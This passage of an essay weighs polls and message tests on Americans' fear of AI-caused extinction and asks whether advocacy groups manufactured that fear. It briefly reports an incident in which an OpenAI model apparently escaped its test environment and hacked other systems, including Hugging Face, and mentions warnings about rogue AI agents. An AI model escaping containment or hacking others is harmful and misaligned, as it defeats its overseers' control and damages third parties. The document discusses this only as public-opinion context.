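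Changing the subject raises a similar problem, the one that bothers Ng. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise advocates that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting mobilisation, and that harms closer to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern. The narrative that Engagious found most compelling begins with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describes an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ends with catastrophe. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction can use this order honestly if he also cares about the jobs and the children, and if the law he wants would help them. If he wants only a moratorium on systems far more powerful than today's, he should probably tell people that it won't restore lost jobs.

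## Does wording create the fear? Polls and later message tests

Before the Campaign for AI Safety existed, many Americans already worried that AI might end humanity. Monmouth University's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) found that 44% were very or somewhat worried. In late January 2023, when Samoylov by his own account still thought AGI was nonsense, Monmouth University (2023) found that 55% were. His surveys and both open letters came too late to cause that rise.

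Both times, interviewers used the same wording to ask how worried people were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and offered the same four answers. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, summarised the second result as 55% saying that AI could pose such a threat, but the question was about worry, and someone can think a disaster is possible without worrying about it.

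The two polls led up to this question differently, though. Before this question in 2023, Monmouth asked about ChatGPT, about students cheating with it, and about whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. The 2015 poll had none of these questions, and the comparison with drugs might well make people think of danger. The 2023 poll also had a margin of error of 5.7 points, and if the 2015 sample needs a similar adjustment for its design, the rise is 11 points, give or take about 8. Worry probably rose, but it's hard to say by how much.

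Stein-Perlman also suspected that Monmouth's definition of AI, which mentions computers "being able to think for themselves", was scary enough to make the answers more negative. That could have raised both figures, but it can't explain the difference between them, since Monmouth used the same definition both times.

Monmouth's polls found similar levels of worry about AI whether or not people followed news about it. In 2015, 44% of people who had heard a lot about recent developments were worried, compared with 47% of those who had heard nothing. Levels of worry were again similar in 2023, when the share who had heard a lot had risen from 12% to 35%. This suggests that publicity was not frightening people, but only weakly, because people who follow AI news often like AI.

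### Concern after the spring of 2023

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare. The polling company YouGov has one of the few useful series on extinction. It asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov asked 20,810 American adults in early April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter (YouGov, 2023), and 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the figure for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives the next two figures.

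| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by 10 points in the twenty months after Samoylov began recruiting, when it should have risen if the charge against him were right. The later polls have margins of error of around 4 points, so the small changes between them mean little, but a 10-point fall is too large to be chance. A critic could reply that the pause letter had raised the April 2023 figure, and that worry faded once newspapers stopped covering it. That may be right, in which case publicity can raise concern for a while, but the Campaign's billboards and surveys didn't sustain it.

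The critics' best evidence comes from a different series of polls, in which Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT became famous, the two open letters appeared and the Campaign started work during the same period, so the timing fits nearly any explanation. The question also doesn't separate people worried about extinction from people worried about scams or school essays.

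People can tell a pollster they're concerned about AI without thinking about it often, so it helps to know how much they worry day to day. On 14 April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults in an online poll how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves or society. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls updated until early 2024, reports that 8% worried a lot or nearly all the time, 21% a fair amount, and 71% only a little or not at all. Rethink Priorities asked again at the start of June, just after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The share who worried at least a fair amount had gone from 29% to 32%, a change small enough that it could be chance. Any panic about AI that spring does not seem to have reached most Americans.

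### Whether the phrases spread

Samoylov tested "God-like AI" because people were already using it, and the Financial Times had printed it in April 2023. "Dangerous AI" and "superintelligent AI" are too common to trace to the surveys. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and a minister could talk about dangerous AI without having heard of a survey. Good evidence that the surveys spread a phrase would be a speechwriter or editor saying they took it from the results, or at least a phrase that was rare before the tests and common soon after.

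Search data also weaken the charge that extinction talk went mainstream. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers concede that search counts are a rough and volatile guide. People can also fear something without searching for it.

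The fear in the polls doesn't depend on loaded phrases. Monmouth and YouGov asked in plain words about AI as a possible threat to the human race, without calling it godlike, dangerous or superintelligent, and roughly half of Americans said they were worried.

### The polls of autumn 2026

By September 2026 concern was widespread. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults the same week, about two thirds rated the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity as "moderate" or higher, 17% were almost certain that it could, and 22% saw a very small risk or none.

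"Terrified" is Landymore's word, whereas the respondents had estimated a chance. A "moderate" chance could mean 5% to one person and 50% to another. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes what appears to be the same result much more soberly.

At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It is easy to be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported on a blunter question about AI ending humanity, and that month even among liberals only 61% were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to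 do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in a poll by the research centre AP-NORC, and that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. It's less clear how much these views affect votes. In a live discussion of a poll of voters by The Argument, an American magazine, the speaker Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make the issue matter more to the public, and worried that it would take a crisis.

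### How a question changes the answer

Wording has large effects on polls, and an advocate who wants an alarming headline can get one honestly. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, worked with YouGov on a poll of American voters. According to AI Impacts' list, 76% were at least somewhat concerned about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race, compared with 46% and 43% in YouGov's own polls that April and November. Voters differ a little from adults in general, but the answer options probably matter more. The institute's respondents could say they were extremely, very, somewhat or not at all concerned, so three of the four answers counted as concern.

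Estimates of the risk are even less stable. In March 2023 the polling company Public First asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a hundred years and offered six answers. The median answer was 1%. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of extinction by 2100, and the median was 15%. American opinion surely didn't change that much in under three months. Most people have no number in mind until someone asks, so they look for hints in the question.

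People also agree readily when a poll gives them a statement to agree or disagree with. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll, half of the Americans polled agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. When YouGov asked people to judge nine possible causes of extinction separately in 2023, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. AI ranked near the bottom of the list, at 44%.

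Support for policy also changes with the wording. In early April 2023, 69% of people in YouGov's large poll backed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development after reading a message in favour of one. YouGov changed some of the questions for a follow-up eight days later, and support was 58%. When Rethink Priorities showed people arguments on both sides that same week, support was 51%. These were different samples, so the comparison is rough. But 46% of people were concerned about extinction in both YouGov polls, which suggests that it's easier to persuade people to support a policy than to make them afraid.

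### Experiments with messages

None of these polls randomised the wording. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, did so in 2018 with about 2,000 Americans. They randomly assigned each person a statement that AI, robots, or AI and robots require careful management. About 82% agreed overall. AI Impacts gives 83% for the statement about AI alone, so the two versions with robots must have averaged nearly the same. Agreement varied more over time than with the wording, rising to 91% for the AI statement when the Centre repeated it in a survey dated February 2023, again before the Campaign existed. However, people can think a technology needs careful management without being afraid of it, and the word "robots" is unlikely to affect answers as strongly as "extinction" might.

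The Existential Risk Observatory, which Weiss-Blatt also criticised, came closer to addressing the disputed question by asking people to rate their concern before and after a news item. These ratings can't show whether the concern lasts.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues ran a choice task, which ranks messages but doesn't measure how worried people are. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, the 1,063 American respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, which is plenty for a reliable ranking.

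Messages about jobs ranked first on average. Messages about children also did well, and more evenly than any other theme. Existential risk ranked last. The claim in the paper's abstract that it came last "across all demographics" is slightly overstated, since it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds and fifth in some other groups.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. In the mental health theme, one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's result. Without that message, people picked mental health messages as best about as often as worst. An unlucky choice of extinction messages could have lowered that theme's result in the same way.

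Still, Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme mattered more than its presentation. If so, a better phrase for extinction may do little to frighten people. The results don't show whether the extinction messages were frightening, because respondents were choosing what they found compelling. A person may find a message about extinction horrible to read and still think that jobs are a better reason to sign a petition.

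This paper is probably not the large British study that Ng objected to. He complained about campaigners switching to the environment, among other subjects, but the environment wasn't one of the paper's themes.

The Engagious dial tests in the summer of 2026 are the most interesting of these studies, but also the least rigorous. In the first round, in July, Engagious tested a script that used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round, in August, the full story of the escaped OpenAI model came out, including that it had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of what had happened. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and people who had dismissed talk of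 future catastrophes as fearmongering began to find them plausible.

Engagious attributes the difference to the real example, which probably did help. But the second script also admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood science fiction. It replaced a weak argument, that AI makes people dumber, with a stronger one, that it is dehumanising. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two scripts, and the summary gives no scores or participant numbers.

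### Two readings of the weak results

Both later tests suggest that fear of extinction is hard to create, even for researchers who want to create it and have professional help. Trippenbach and colleagues found extinction the weakest of the subjects they tested, and Engagious couldn't persuade conservatives until there was a real incident to describe. The Campaign for AI Safety, a small Australian group with very little money, is unlikely to have done better in 2023 by changing its adjectives.

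Critics such as Ng can accept all of that, because they object to the next step. Trippenbach and colleagues openly propose to engage people on jobs and children, and then to use the resulting pressure for measures that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability rules. They also warn that opponents may call this a moral panic.

The campaigners seem to be using an existing fear more than creating one. In Monmouth's polls, 72% of Americans already thought in 2015 that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, and 73% thought so in January 2023. Engagious found that people supported the six policy proposals it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants those laws may not need to frighten anyone about extinction.

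### Other causes of the concern

Concern might have grown by the autumn of 2026 for many other reasons. Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Landymore notes that in the days before the Politico poll came out, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Only 26% of respondents to that poll thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. Ortutay and Sanders add that data centres had become an issue in major election races.

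Using AI may also affect how much people fear it. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The difference could come from using the tools, or from the kind of person who tries new software and reads about it.

Party politics seems to matter more now than it did in 2023. That year, YouGov found 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity. Concern has since risen by 19 points among liberals and stayed the same among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. A slogan that frightened everyone who heard it should have raised concern in both groups. President Trump's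 opposition to a slowdown may have reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents. The executives' warnings might also have contributed, since liberals were the ones who found them convincing in the dial tests. This is a guess based on a few focus groups. The Politico poll also found a much smaller gap between the parties, with 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk.

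National polls can't separate these causes, because the same people heard about the incidents, the resignation, the executives and the data centres within a few weeks. They are even less suited to detecting the effect of a radio advertisement in Cairns. To measure that effect, Samoylov could have surveyed Cairns and a similar city before and after the advertisement ran, and compared the changes. But with 1,000 people per survey, he could have been confident only of an effect larger than about 6 percentage points, and the 4,000 interviews would have cost far more than the Campaign had in the bank.
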